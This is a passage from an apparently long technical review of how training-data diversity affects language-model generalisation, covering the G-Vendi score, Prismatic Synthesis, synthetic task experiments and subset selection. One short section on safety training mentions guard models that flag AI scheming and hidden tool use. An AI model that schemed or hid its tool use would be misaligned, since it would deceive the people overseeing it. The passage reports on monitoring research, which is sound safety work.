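In *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the loss behaves almost linearly around the pretrained model and gradients change only slightly, which supports measuring gradients once, before training. But small departures from linearity can add up over a whole dataset. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) trained models with and without particular groups of synthetic examples and recorded the change in loss on a reference set. They compared each group's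 effect with the average effect of its members when added one at a time. To first order, effects add up, so the average should predict the group's effect well. It predicted the group's effect only weakly.

Jiao and Xiong then built groups whose members had nearly the same average effect but came from between one and 20 topic clusters. The true effects of these groups differed widely. When they continued pretraining a model with 400 million weights, its results on free-form generation tasks improved by 16.9 per cent with groups chosen by true effect, 6.3 per cent with groups chosen by individual effects and 4.7 per cent with random groups. The value of training data therefore depends on how examples interact. But examples can either reinforce or cancel each other's effects, so the result doesn't imply that the most varied group is the best one.

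The uniform prior is harder to defend, because nobody wants a model to be equally good at everything that could produce a gradient, including random characters. In practice, Jung and colleagues restrict the prior by choosing the pool. If every example is a sensible maths problem, examples with varied gradients will probably cover varied maths. They acknowledge that the score is informative only when data quality is carefully controlled, and that it can't compare two datasets from completely different sources. They suggest that a future version could also measure relevance to a target.

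### Computing G-Vendi

The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a small proxy model. Jung and colleagues use Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion weights, without training it further. For each example, compute the gradient of its loss on the response, given the instruction.
2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Reduce each gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection. To get each new number, multiply every entry of the gradient by a random sign, +1 or -1, and add up the results. Use the same signs for every example, and rescale so that lengths stay close to 1. (The formula in the paper omits the rescaling.)
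4. Compute the Vendi score of the projected gradients, with dot products as similarities.

The second step departs from the argument about influence. In the first-order formula, an example's effect grows with the length of its gradient. After normalisation, an example that the model already predicts almost perfectly counts as much as one that would change it substantially. One reason to normalise is that other researchers use gradient length to estimate difficulty, which G-Vendi is not meant to measure. But a set can then score well because of examples from which the model would learn very little.

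As with embeddings, opposite vectors count as duplicates, even though training on one such example raises the loss on the other.

Random projection to 1,024 dimensions typically changes the dot product of two perpendicular gradients of length 1 by only about $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 0.03. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether such errors affect the choice of data in *Spokes*, a method that selects pretraining data by maximising G-Vendi. They selected half of 200,000 documents using 1,024 dimensions and again using 17,920, and the two selections overlapped by 95.5 per cent.

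The projection caps G-Vendi at 1,024, because a Vendi score based on cosine similarity can't exceed the number of dimensions, though Jung and colleagues describe G-Vendi as unbounded. The cap hardly matters for the fine-tuning sets whose scores they list, which range from about 52 to 104. It could matter for Lee and colleagues, who raised the score of a 500,000-document sample from 315 to about 800.

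Gradients take more compute than embeddings because they require a backward pass as well as a forward one. Lee and colleagues save time by using only gradients from the last few layers. In a check on 100 documents, similarities from the last two layers of Qwen3-0.6B-Base had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with those from the full gradient. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the proxy that Jung and colleagues used, the correlation was only 0.26 with two layers but 0.92 with three, which suggests that the shortcut needs checking for each model.

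### The 300-run study

Jung and colleagues tested G-Vendi on mathematics and on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each, they generated a pool of 1.5 million examples by repeatedly showing Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct five examples from an existing dataset and asking it for a new example. The maths examples shown to the model came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

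They drew 300 subsets from the two pools. NVIDIA's *Prismatic Synthesis*, the project page, puts the number of maths subsets at 180. These contained 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples, and the NLI subsets 10,000 or 50,000. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each maths subset and DeBERTa-v3-large, a smaller classifier, on each NLI subset. They tested each model on seven benchmarks that had played no part in generating the data. To stop easy benchmarks from dominating, they divided each accuracy by that of a reference model trained on the whole pool:

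$$\text{performance} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{b=1}^{7} \frac{\text{accuracy of the model on benchmark } b}{\text{accuracy of the reference model on benchmark } b}$$

A model that gets 30 per cent where the reference model gets 40 scores 0.75 on that benchmark. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each score with performance. The maths figures are for subsets of 100,000. The paper gives the same size for NLI, although no NLI subset was that large.

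| Score | Maths, out-of-distribution | NLI, out-of-distribution | Maths, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Entropy of reasoning skills, labelled by a language model | 0.812 | not tested | 0.695 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.614 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.751 | 0.806 | 0.574 |
| Entropy of two-word sequences | 0.736 | 0.664 | 0.548 |
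| Average perplexity | -0.631 | 0.597 | -0.341 |

G-Vendi has the highest correlation in every column. Its lead over the Vendi score on embeddings is wide in maths and narrow in NLI, even though the embedding model was 14 times the size of the gradient proxy. The correlation for perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a model, changes sign between the two tasks, so perplexity would be useless as a general guide.

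On out-of-distribution tests, models trained on 10,000 varied maths examples often beat models trained on 100,000 less varied ones. Some of the larger sets that did worse were deliberately narrow, so this doesn't show that 10,000 well-chosen examples beat 100,000 random ones. Results on the in-distribution tests, the test sections of GSM8K and MATH, depended mainly on the size of the training set. A very low G-Vendi score (below about 40 for sets of 100,000) hurt these results, but above that level more diversity did not reliably help. This partly supports Havrilla and colleagues' view that diversity matters mostly for out-of-distribution tests, though the correlation between diversity and in-distribution results is still 0.78. Some of the out-of-distribution tests are also fairly close to the training data. For example, GSM-IC, one of the seven maths benchmarks, consists of GSM8K problems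 with irrelevant information added.

### How the subsets were made to differ

Random subsets of one pool all have about the same diversity, so Jung and colleagues used four methods to spread them out:

- Some subsets were plain random samples.
- For higher diversity, they clustered the pool with k-means and sampled evenly across the clusters, which favours examples from sparse regions.
- For lower diversity, they started from a few random examples and repeatedly added others whose similarity to at least one member exceeded a threshold.
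- For intermediate values, they mixed pairs of the other subsets.

The subsets were built by clustering the data using both gradients and embeddings, so that they would vary in both kinds of diversity. Clustering only by gradient would have strongly favoured G-Vendi. Using both makes the comparison between the two Vendi scores reasonably fair. The comparison is less fair to the entropy of reasoning skills or of two-word sequences, because no subsets were built to vary in those.

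The comparison may still favour G-Vendi, even against embedding-based measures. The paper does not report how many subsets came from each kind of clustering or how widely diversity varied within each group. If the least diverse subsets, which produced the worst models, mostly came from clustering by gradient similarity, they would raise G-Vendi's correlation with performance the most. A cleaner test would check whether G-Vendi still predicted performance better on only the subsets built from embeddings, but Jung and colleagues do not report one.

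The subsets may also differ in quality, because the design doesn't hold difficulty or correctness constant across them. Jung and colleagues treat quality as controlled because all examples in a pool came from the same generator and prompt. This rules out large differences between sources, but the generator doesn't do equally well on every kind of problem. A set generated from a few similar problems may contain many that are too easy, or many that share the same mistake. Sampling from sparse clusters may bring in harder problems.

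### Whether the proxy matters

The argument for using gradients is about the model being trained, but G-Vendi takes its gradients from a different, usually smaller, proxy model. Jung and colleagues tried three proxies on the maths subsets of 10,000 examples.

| Proxy | Correlation with the original G-Vendi | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct (original) | 1 | 0.898 |
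| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.899 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, without instruction tuning | 0.811 | 0.772 |

The choice of model family made little difference, though the Llama proxy, which shared a base model with the model being trained, did slightly better. Instruction tuning mattered more. Three other models, fine-tuned on five of the subsets, also did better with the more diverse ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, out-of-distribution accuracy varied by up to 25.4 per cent between subsets of equal size.

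The NLI results are a harder test. DeBERTa is a classifier with a different architecture from Qwen, yet Qwen's gradients predicted DeBERTa's performance about as well as they predicted Llama's. This makes the score more useful in practice, but it makes the theoretical argument less important, because one model's gradients can hardly describe the weight updates of a model with a different architecture. Perhaps G-Vendi works because a gradient usefully describes what an example requires, whichever model computes it.

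### What similar gradients have in common

To find out what G-Vendi measures, Jung and colleagues generated two sets of maths problems and controlled the source of variety in each. Each prompt to the generator contained seed problems as examples and a persona, a short description of a person to write for. DiverseReason used 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas. DiversePersona used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas, so its subjects and phrasings varied widely but it had few patterns of reasoning. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

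| Dataset | Performance | G-Vendi | Vendi score on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason, 10,000 examples | 54.77 (3.49) | 63.22 (1.05) | 22.03 (0.89) |
| DiversePersona, 10,000 examples | 38.15 (8.02) | 51.94 (1.24) | 24.49 (0.45) |
| DiverseReason, 50,000 examples | 63.48 (2.59) | 103.63 (1.25) | 30.79 (0.52) |
| DiversePersona, 50,000 examples | 42.14 (6.92) | 87.86 (1.19) | 31.16 (0.59) |

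At both sizes, DiverseReason produced much better models and had a higher G-Vendi score. The Vendi score on embeddings gives the wrong order at 10,000 examples. At 50,000, the difference between the two datasets' scores is smaller than either standard deviation, so the embedding score does not clearly separate them.

This comparison is more convincing than the correlations because the researchers deliberately changed the kind of variety while nearly everything else stayed the same. But it is only one comparison, and counting the seed problems would also have given the right answer. The table also shows that G-Vendi is suitable only for comparing sets of equal size. G-Vendi is higher for the 50,000 examples of DiversePersona than for the 10,000 of DiverseReason, although the smaller set gave a far better model.

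Jung and colleagues conclude that gradients capture how a problem is solved. One of their examples is a problem about three children's Pokémon cards. Its nearest neighbour by embedding is another problem about Pokémon cards, while its nearest neighbour by gradient is about lemons but involves a similar chain of comparisons.

The Pokémon problem and the lemon problem may have similar gradients because their solutions are worded similarly. Both solutions begin "To solve the problem step by step, we start with", whereas the solution to the other card problem opens differently. In both of Jung and colleagues' other illustrations, the neighbour by gradient also has a solution that starts in nearly the same words as the original's, though in one of those pairs the two problems need rather different arithmetic. Since the gradient comes from the loss on the response, it is bound to reflect the response's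 wording as well as its reasoning. Wording and reasoning probably go together in this pool, where one generator wrote every solution, but they may not elsewhere. Jung and colleagues also looked at whole clusters of gradients and found that many were hard to interpret.

Long responses make this problem worse. Jin and colleagues report that in reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that models write before an answer, signals based on loss, embeddings or gradients mostly reflect length, verbosity and style. They perturb the model's weights several times and record the loss on each trace's first 1,000 tokens, which avoids computing gradients. They prove that examples with similar patterns of loss have similar gradients during fine-tuning, and they sample from clusters of these patterns.

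Embeddings may contain more information about reasoning than the Vendi score extracts from them. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes seven synthetic maths datasets whose seed data contained different percentages of GSM8K. A diversity score computed from embeddings had a correlation of 0.973 with the accuracy of the fine-tuned models, even though ordinary clustering of the same embeddings did not detect differences in problem structure. This is an easier test than comparing 180 subsets of one pool, because the seven datasets differ in one respect, the percentage of GSM8K in their seed data. Still, the result suggests that part of G-Vendi's advantage over rival scores may come from how those scores summarise embeddings.

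### Prismatic Synthesis

Jung and colleagues went on to use gradients to create data. Prismatic Synthesis starts with a seed dataset and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the projected gradient of every example in the dataset and group the gradients with k-means, using one cluster for every 100 examples.
2. Show a language model a few examples from the dataset and ask it for new ones.
3. Assign each new example to its nearest cluster, and keep it only if the cluster is among the smaller half.

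The dataset therefore grows where it has the fewest examples. The method does not maximise G-Vendi directly, and it relies on the generator producing unusual examples often enough to make filtering worthwhile. Unusual examples are also more likely to be wrong, so for maths, the researchers had a second model write three solutions to each problem and kept the problem only if at least two agreed. They also removed anything that resembled a test question.

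The NLI version, PrismNLI, contains 515,000 examples. DeBERTa-v3-large trained on it averaged 74.28 per cent on eight benchmarks, against 66.18 per cent for the best combination of existing datasets, which had 943,000 examples. The base model was the same and PrismNLI was smaller, so neither the base model nor the amount of data can explain the gain. The choice of generator might explain it, since Qwen2.5-72B wrote all of PrismNLI, while people and ChatGPT wrote the other data.

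For maths, the seed was 94,000 problems from the Open R1 project, and the final dataset, PrismMath, has a million examples. Its solutions are long reasoning traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PrismMath gave PrismMath-7B, which averaged 75.25 per cent on seven benchmarks. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose training data came from DeepSeek-R1 itself, averaged 72.80 per cent and did worse than PrismMath-7B on six of the seven.

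Jung and colleagues also generated 100,000 maths examples without step 3, and another 100,000 using personas, to separate the effect of diversification from that of generating more data. Performance with both levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, while performance with Prismatic Synthesis kept improving. The persona method did best below 5,000 examples. This comparison is the most relevant evidence that the gradient filter helps, but because the two alternatives stop at 100,000 examples, it doesn't show how a million undiversified examples would have compared with PrismMath.

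*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes a filter for reasoning data that uses gradients. The filter raised the typical distance between examples' gradients by 35 per cent for medical data and 14 per cent for maths. This confirms only that the filter works as intended. Typical distance also has the same weakness as average distance.

### Where the compared models started

Comparing PrismMath-7B with its rivals shows the effect of the training data only if the models started from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. Jung and colleagues first wrote that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the same base model as theirs, which NVIDIA identified on the project page as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. But NVIDIA's catalogue entry for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lists the starting point as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been instruction-tuned. In their abstract for the NeurIPS conference, Jung and colleagues no longer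 claim that the models shared a base model.

Only one of the four competing models started from the same model. Open R1's *OpenR1-Qwen-7B* is a fine-tuned version of the instruction-tuned maths model, according to its model card. The cards for OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker-7B* and *OpenThinker2-7B* list the starting model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model without the specialised maths training.

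| Model | Starting checkpoint | Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrismMath-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 million | 75.25 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | unknown | 72.80 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.14 million | 72.36 |
| OpenR1-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 94,000 | 71.14 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 114,000 | 59.27 |

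The models' different starting points affect the results. PrismMath-7B's biggest lead over R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8K, where it scores 95.95 per cent against 89.91. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct already scored 96.11 there before further training, so training on PrismMath contributed nothing to this lead, which makes up about a third of the total difference between the two models. The 2.4-point lead on AIME 2024, a competition exam, could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.9. The 5-point lead on AIME 2025 is harder to attribute to chance.

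PrismMath-7B beats OpenR1-Qwen-7B, which started from the same checkpoint, by 4.1 points on average. But PrismMath-7B had more than ten times as much training data, generated from the problems OpenR1-Qwen-7B was trained on. OpenThinker2-7B had slightly more data than PrismMath-7B and started from a less specialised checkpoint. None of the four comparisons holds both the checkpoint and the amount of data constant, so the benchmark table can't show how much of PrismMath-7B's success is due to diversity.

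## Experiments that vary the number of distinct tasks or contexts

Real datasets rarely differ only in diversity, so even careful comparisons between them leave room for other explanations. Researchers who invent the training task can vary the number of distinct tasks or contexts while keeping the model, the format and the amount of data the same. If models trained on more varied data then generalise better, the extra variety is the likely cause.

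### Rewriting strings

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small models to replace one sequence of letters in a string with another. Each input consists of a rule and a string. Given the rule "at → oon" and the string "matcat", the model should output "mooncat", replacing only the leftmost "at" and copying everything else. The rule corresponds to an instruction, and the string to the material it applies to.

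The models had six layers and started from random weights, so they could not have learned the task beforehand. Every training set contained one million examples, but the number of rules varied. A set with 100 rules had 10,000 examples of each, while a set with 100,000 rules had ten of each. The test used 100,000 examples whose rules did not appear in training.

Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always learned to apply unseen ones, while those trained on fewer than about 300 never did, however many examples of each rule they had. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules, though other passages in the paper give 500. This is strong evidence that variety caused the generalisation, because adding rules also reduced the number of examples per rule, which on its own should have made learning harder.

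In a second version of the task, some rules did not apply to the string they were given with, and the model had to return that string unchanged. Models trained on few rules returned almost every string unchanged, which was correct only when the rule did not apply. Generalisation again required about 400 rules. Results were similar whether 10 or 50 per cent of the examples had inapplicable rules.

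### Rare rules and similar rules

In these experiments every rule had the same number of examples, whereas real instruction data contain a few very common tasks and many rare ones. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) made the number of examples per rule follow a power law in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, a longer version of the study. Accuracy fell steeply with 1,000 rules once the distribution became too uneven, but hardly fell with 10,000 or more.

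Rarity alone can't explain the fall. Zhang and colleagues say that rules with a share below 0.1 per cent are hardly visible to the model, but 0.1 per cent of a million examples is 1,000, and other models generalised with only a handful of examples per rule. Perhaps the common rules took up so much of the training that the model learned them individually. Balance mattered when the number of rules was close to the threshold but had little effect when it was far above it.

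Training on many rules was not enough when the rules were too similar, which in Stirling's terms is variety without enough disparity. The researchers restricted the strings in the rules to one of three patterns: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated blocks (abcabc) or mirrored blocks (abccbaabc). Models trained on long repetitions of a single pattern handled new rules of the same kind but scored zero on rules with shorter repetitions or none. Combining the first two patterns did not help, but combining all three did if the set had more than 500 rules, and accuracy was high with 5,000.

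Generalisation also required variety in the training strings. In the next experiment, the text to be replaced occurred a fixed number of times in each training string, but one to 20 times in the test strings. The table gives the accuracy on unseen rules.

| Occurrences in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
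| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Varying the strings raised accuracy from near zero to a moderate level with 500 rules, but nothing helped with 200. The threshold also depends on the test. In the original experiment 1,000 rules were enough, but in this table they gave accuracies of only 0.28 to 0.71 unless the training strings were mixed.

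### From rewriting to algebra and code

Pretrained models can already replace strings, so the researchers gave Llama-2-7B the harder task of replacing a word in a sentence and then encrypting the replacement by shifting its letters. Fine-tuning on few instructions again produced a model that solved only the cases where nothing had to change. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) also used algebra in *ONLY-IF*. Given a rule such as $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, a model had to find the matching part of a long expression and rewrite it. With the total held at 50,000 examples, training on more rules improved accuracy on unseen rules.

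The algebra experiments also included a specialist, a model tested on more deeply nested expressions for rules it had already been trained on. Adding examples of other rules to its training data improved accuracy at first, but accuracy fell when the new examples displaced too many of those for the specialist's own rules.

The researchers found a similar peak in real code. They fine-tuned two code models on 20,000 examples and replaced up to a quarter of the programming examples with general instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both.

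| General examples out of 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeQwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Both models did best with 2,000 general examples, and DeepSeek-Coder had lost nearly all of its gain at 5,000. But this evidence is much weaker than that from the rewriting experiments. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and at its peak DeepSeek-Coder solved ten more of them than the baseline did, while its MBPP score fell slightly. Every mixture is also compared with the same baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, they would all look good. The two models' results for 4,000 general examples are identical on all four tests, which suggests a copying error.

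Zhang and colleagues report larger gains for a general-purpose model. They started with 80,000 examples from UltraInteract, a collection of maths, code and logic problems. Replacing 10,000 of these with broader instructions from OpenOrca raised the average score from 41.7 to 46.1. Nearly all of the gain came from a test of how precisely the model follows instructions, where the score rose from 24.7 to 40.8. Without that test, the average rose only from 51.6 to 51.9. The OpenOrca data resembled that test, so the experiment mainly shows that training data should cover the skills a developer wants. It provides little evidence that variety improved the model's reasoning.

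### Learning a regression from examples

A second line of experiments concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines how many tasks a model must be pretrained on before it can learn a new one this way.

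Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The model receives a sequence of up to 16 pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is another list of eight numbers and $y$ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in $x$ and $w$, plus random noise. It has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs. The researchers fixed the number of different tasks, $M$, but drew fresh inputs and noise for every sequence, so no sequence was repeated, although the same tasks came up many times.

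An advantage of regression is that the best possible predictions are known. If the $M$ pretraining tasks are the only ones that exist, the best estimate of $w$ is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{memorising}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and tasks that fit the examples well get more weight. If $w$ can instead be any list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

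$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, $y$ lists their outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression finds the $w$ that fits the examples, shrunk slightly towards zero.

In a version where $w$ is a single number, the noise variance is 0.25 and the two pretraining tasks are $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. The new task is $w = 2$, and the prompt contains the pair (1, 2) twice. The memorising estimator puts almost all its weight on the closer pretraining task, $w = 1$, and gives an estimate of 1. Ridge regression gives 4/2.25, or 1.78. With ten copies of the pair, ridge regression would give 1.95, while the memorising estimator would still give 1.

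With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the trained model behaved like the memorising estimator, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and with enough tasks it solved new ones about as well as ridge regression. This is surprising because the memorising estimator has the lower training loss, so the model generalised by not fully minimising its training objective.

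The change in performance was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues define the threshold by the effect of more data. Below it, training on more sequences from the same tasks makes the model more like the memorising estimator, so it performs worse on new tasks. Above it, the same training makes the model more like ridge regression. The threshold was about $2^{11.5}$ (2,900) tasks for a four-layer model and between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ (roughly 16,000 to 33,000) for an eight-layer model.

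The threshold also rose in proportion to the length of $w$, doubling when the length doubled from 8 to 16 and again from 16 to 32. This is slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to fill the space, which is exponential in its dimension. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the model's predictions worse.

### Training length and the threshold

It is less clear that a model above the threshold will never start to memorise. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) repeated the regression experiment and added two other kinds of task in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. Even models with enough tasks to keep generalising throughout training drifted slowly towards the memorising estimator. They also kept moving closer to ridge regression, but more slowly. The researchers call this a refutation of the earlier claim, but so far it only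 shows a trend that might eventually hurt performance on new tasks.

Their explanation is a competition between fit and simplicity. A list of all the training tasks fits the data better than a general procedure does, but it takes more information to store. After $N$ steps of training on $D$ tasks, they model the odds as

$$\log \frac{P(\text{memorise})}{P(\text{generalise})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

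where $\Delta L$ is the advantage of memorising in training loss, $\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$ is the penalty for its extra complexity, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the trained models. Early in training the penalty dominates and the model generalises. Longer training increases the first term until memorising wins. More tasks make the list longer and reduce its advantage in loss, so the time until the model memorises grows faster than the number of tasks.

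With only these three constants, the formula predicted the models' behaviour very well across the three kinds of task. The fitted penalty shrinks as width increases, which explains why wider networks memorise more. A larger model may therefore need more varied data than a smaller one to reach the same kind of solution.

Two papers support the idea of a lasting threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) measured how long models took to memorise and found that the time grew without limit as the number of tasks approached about 7,000. Near that threshold, the time was inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the number of tasks and 7,000, so a model trained on 6,300 tasks would take 25 times as long as one trained on 3,500. The paper hypothesises that above 7,000 tasks a model never memorises. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context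 learning* (2026) finds a similar split in a mathematical model, where test loss rises during training with few tasks and falls steadily with many.

### Many tasks and different tasks

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated the number of regression tasks from how much the tasks differ. In their version, $w$ is a direction in ten-dimensional space, so all possible tasks form the surface of a sphere. Training used only directions within a certain angle of a fixed pole, while the tests covered the whole sphere.

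Below about 120 degrees, models did well only on directions inside the training region. Above that angle, they did equally well everywhere, including almost opposite the pole. With noisy data, the change came at about 135 degrees. The researchers also trained 480 models with different angles and with between four and 2,048 tasks. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow region solved new tasks only from that region. Generalising everywhere required both many tasks and a wide angle.

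Goddard and colleagues stress that models can reach their best performance with incomplete data. This is less impressive than it sounds because, in ten dimensions, about 94 per cent of the sphere lies within 120 degrees of the pole and over 99 per cent within 135. The region left out of training was therefore small, although its most remote directions were still more than 50 degrees from any training task.

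On tasks from their own region, the narrow models needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, because they had learned which tasks were likely. The broadly trained models behaved much like least squares and lost this advantage.

Adding training tasks can increase test error if those tasks are poorly matched to the test. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified model when training and test tasks come from different distributions. If the two distributions match well, the error falls steadily as the number of training tasks grows. If the test concentrates on directions that are weak in the training distribution, the error can rise instead, because the additional tasks teach the model more precise expectations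 that are wrong for the test.

### The same facts in more contexts

Diversity can also mean repeating the same content in different surroundings. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, built an artificial corpus from 100 facts and ten templates. Each fact is a pair of tokens, a source and a target, such as a country and its capital. A template produces background tokens with their own statistical pattern and sets the positions of the fact's two tokens. The researchers varied the number of templates each fact appeared in from one to nine, then tested whether the model could complete the fact in a template where it had never appeared. The facts and templates were about equally frequent at every level of diversity, so only their combinations changed.

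The effect of low diversity depended on how the templates differed:

- When only the positions of the facts differed, models whose facts appeared in one or two templates largely failed to recall them in new ones, and more training did not help.
- When only the background statistics differed, low diversity merely delayed recall, because the fixed position told the model where to find the fact.
- When both differed, low diversity again caused a lasting failure, and high diversity slowed learning noticeably.

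The best level of diversity depended on the length of training. After about 3,000 steps, recall was highest for facts that appeared in an intermediate number of templates. By 16,000 steps, recall for the most diverse data had caught up, but recall for the least diverse generally had not. Stopping at 3,000 steps would have made high diversity look harmful.

The models that failed at low diversity had enough capacity to solve the whole problem. Weights that solve it also minimise the training loss on the narrow data, but training did not find them. Retraining only the output layer on diverse data barely improved a model trained on narrow data. When the researchers instead froze the output layer and either the token embeddings or the attention patterns from a well-trained model, the rest of the network learned to recall facts even from narrow data.

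These results show that more of the same narrow data cannot repair the damage. Whether the damage is permanent remains unknown, because the researchers did not retrain the whole failed model on diverse data. The test also becomes easier as diversity rises, because a model trained on a fact in nine templates has to transfer it to only one more.

### Breadth in safety training

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether more varied safety data helps with real text. They trained guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe conversations, and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from the basic training set. For each kind, they compared a single guard trained on the other six with the combined detections of separate guards, each trained on one of those six. The single guard was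 much better at detecting hidden tool use and scheming, but about the same on most other kinds. The comparison somewhat favours the separate guards, because each guard was allowed to wrongly flag 1 per cent of safe conversations, so together they could wrongly flag more in total.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that some additions matter much more than others. In *UniGuard* (2026), removing records of AI agents at work from a guard model's training data lowered its score on one test from 66.4 to 62.4, while removing ordinary prompts, responses or conversations had little effect. In May 2026, Anthropic reported consistent improvements from improving the responses in its alignment data and from varying the data in simple ways, such as adding descriptions of tools that the model did not need.

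### What carries over from synthetic tasks

The synthetic experiments establish that variety can cause generalisation, which correlations alone could not establish. They also show that many examples of a few tasks can't replace a larger number of tasks. But the number of tasks needed depends on the setting. The threshold was about 400 rules for string rewriting, and thousands or tens of thousands of tasks for regression. It varies even within eight-dimensional regression, where Wurgaft and colleagues regard 256 tasks as past the threshold in their setting, far fewer than Raventós and colleagues needed.

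Tasks are also much harder to count in real data. Two string rules are either the same or different, but a request for a bread recipe and one for a cake recipe might count as one task or two. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks. A diversity score is an attempt to do this with embeddings or gradients, and none of these experiments tests whether it works.

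The artificial tasks also leave out most of the drawbacks of diversity. All the rewriting rules are equally useful, equally hard and free of errors, so replacing one with another loses nothing. In a real data pool, unusual examples are more likely to be wrong or irrelevant. Pretraining also matters, because a pretrained model already knows many tasks and may need fewer new ones to learn to follow instructions.

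### Enough diversity or as much as possible

A threshold is a reason to have enough diversity, but not by itself a reason to maximise a diversity score. In the rewriting experiment, increasing the number of rules from 100 to 1,000 turned failure into success, but increasing it further to 100,000 changed very little. The entropy of a uniform distribution over the rules nevertheless keeps rising, from 6.6 bits at 100 rules to 10.0 at 1,000 and 16.6 at 100,000. A similar threshold could also explain why performance in the NovelSum study differed greatly between narrow and broad datasets but little among the broad ones.

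The threshold is also weak evidence on whether diverse selection beats a random sample, because these experiments compare varied data with deliberately narrow data. If a pool contains 1,000 equally common kinds of task, a random sample of 10,000 examples will almost certainly include all of them. Careful selection can help more when the training set must be small or the pool is very uneven. For example, a kind of task that makes up one in 100,000 examples has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of 10,000.

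It still makes sense to aim well above the minimum, because nobody knows what the minimum is for a real collection of instructions, and it probably rises with model size and training length. Extra variety also protects against imbalance, as it did when the rewriting rules followed a power law. It had no downside in the rewriting experiment, but in the others it slowed the learning of facts, displaced useful code examples or taught a model to expect the wrong tasks. Extra variety is therefore most worthwhile when training is long and the additional tasks are relevant and correct.

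## How a diverse subset is selected

The number of ways to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 396,000 has more than 20,000 digits, so no algorithm can compare them all. Practical methods build the subset step by step and differ in the criterion they use at each step. Below, $N$ is the number of examples in the pool and $b$ is the budget, the number of examples to select.

A small pool shows the differences. Five requests are at position 0 on a line, five are at 4 and one is at 10, and two can be selected.

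### Farthest point first

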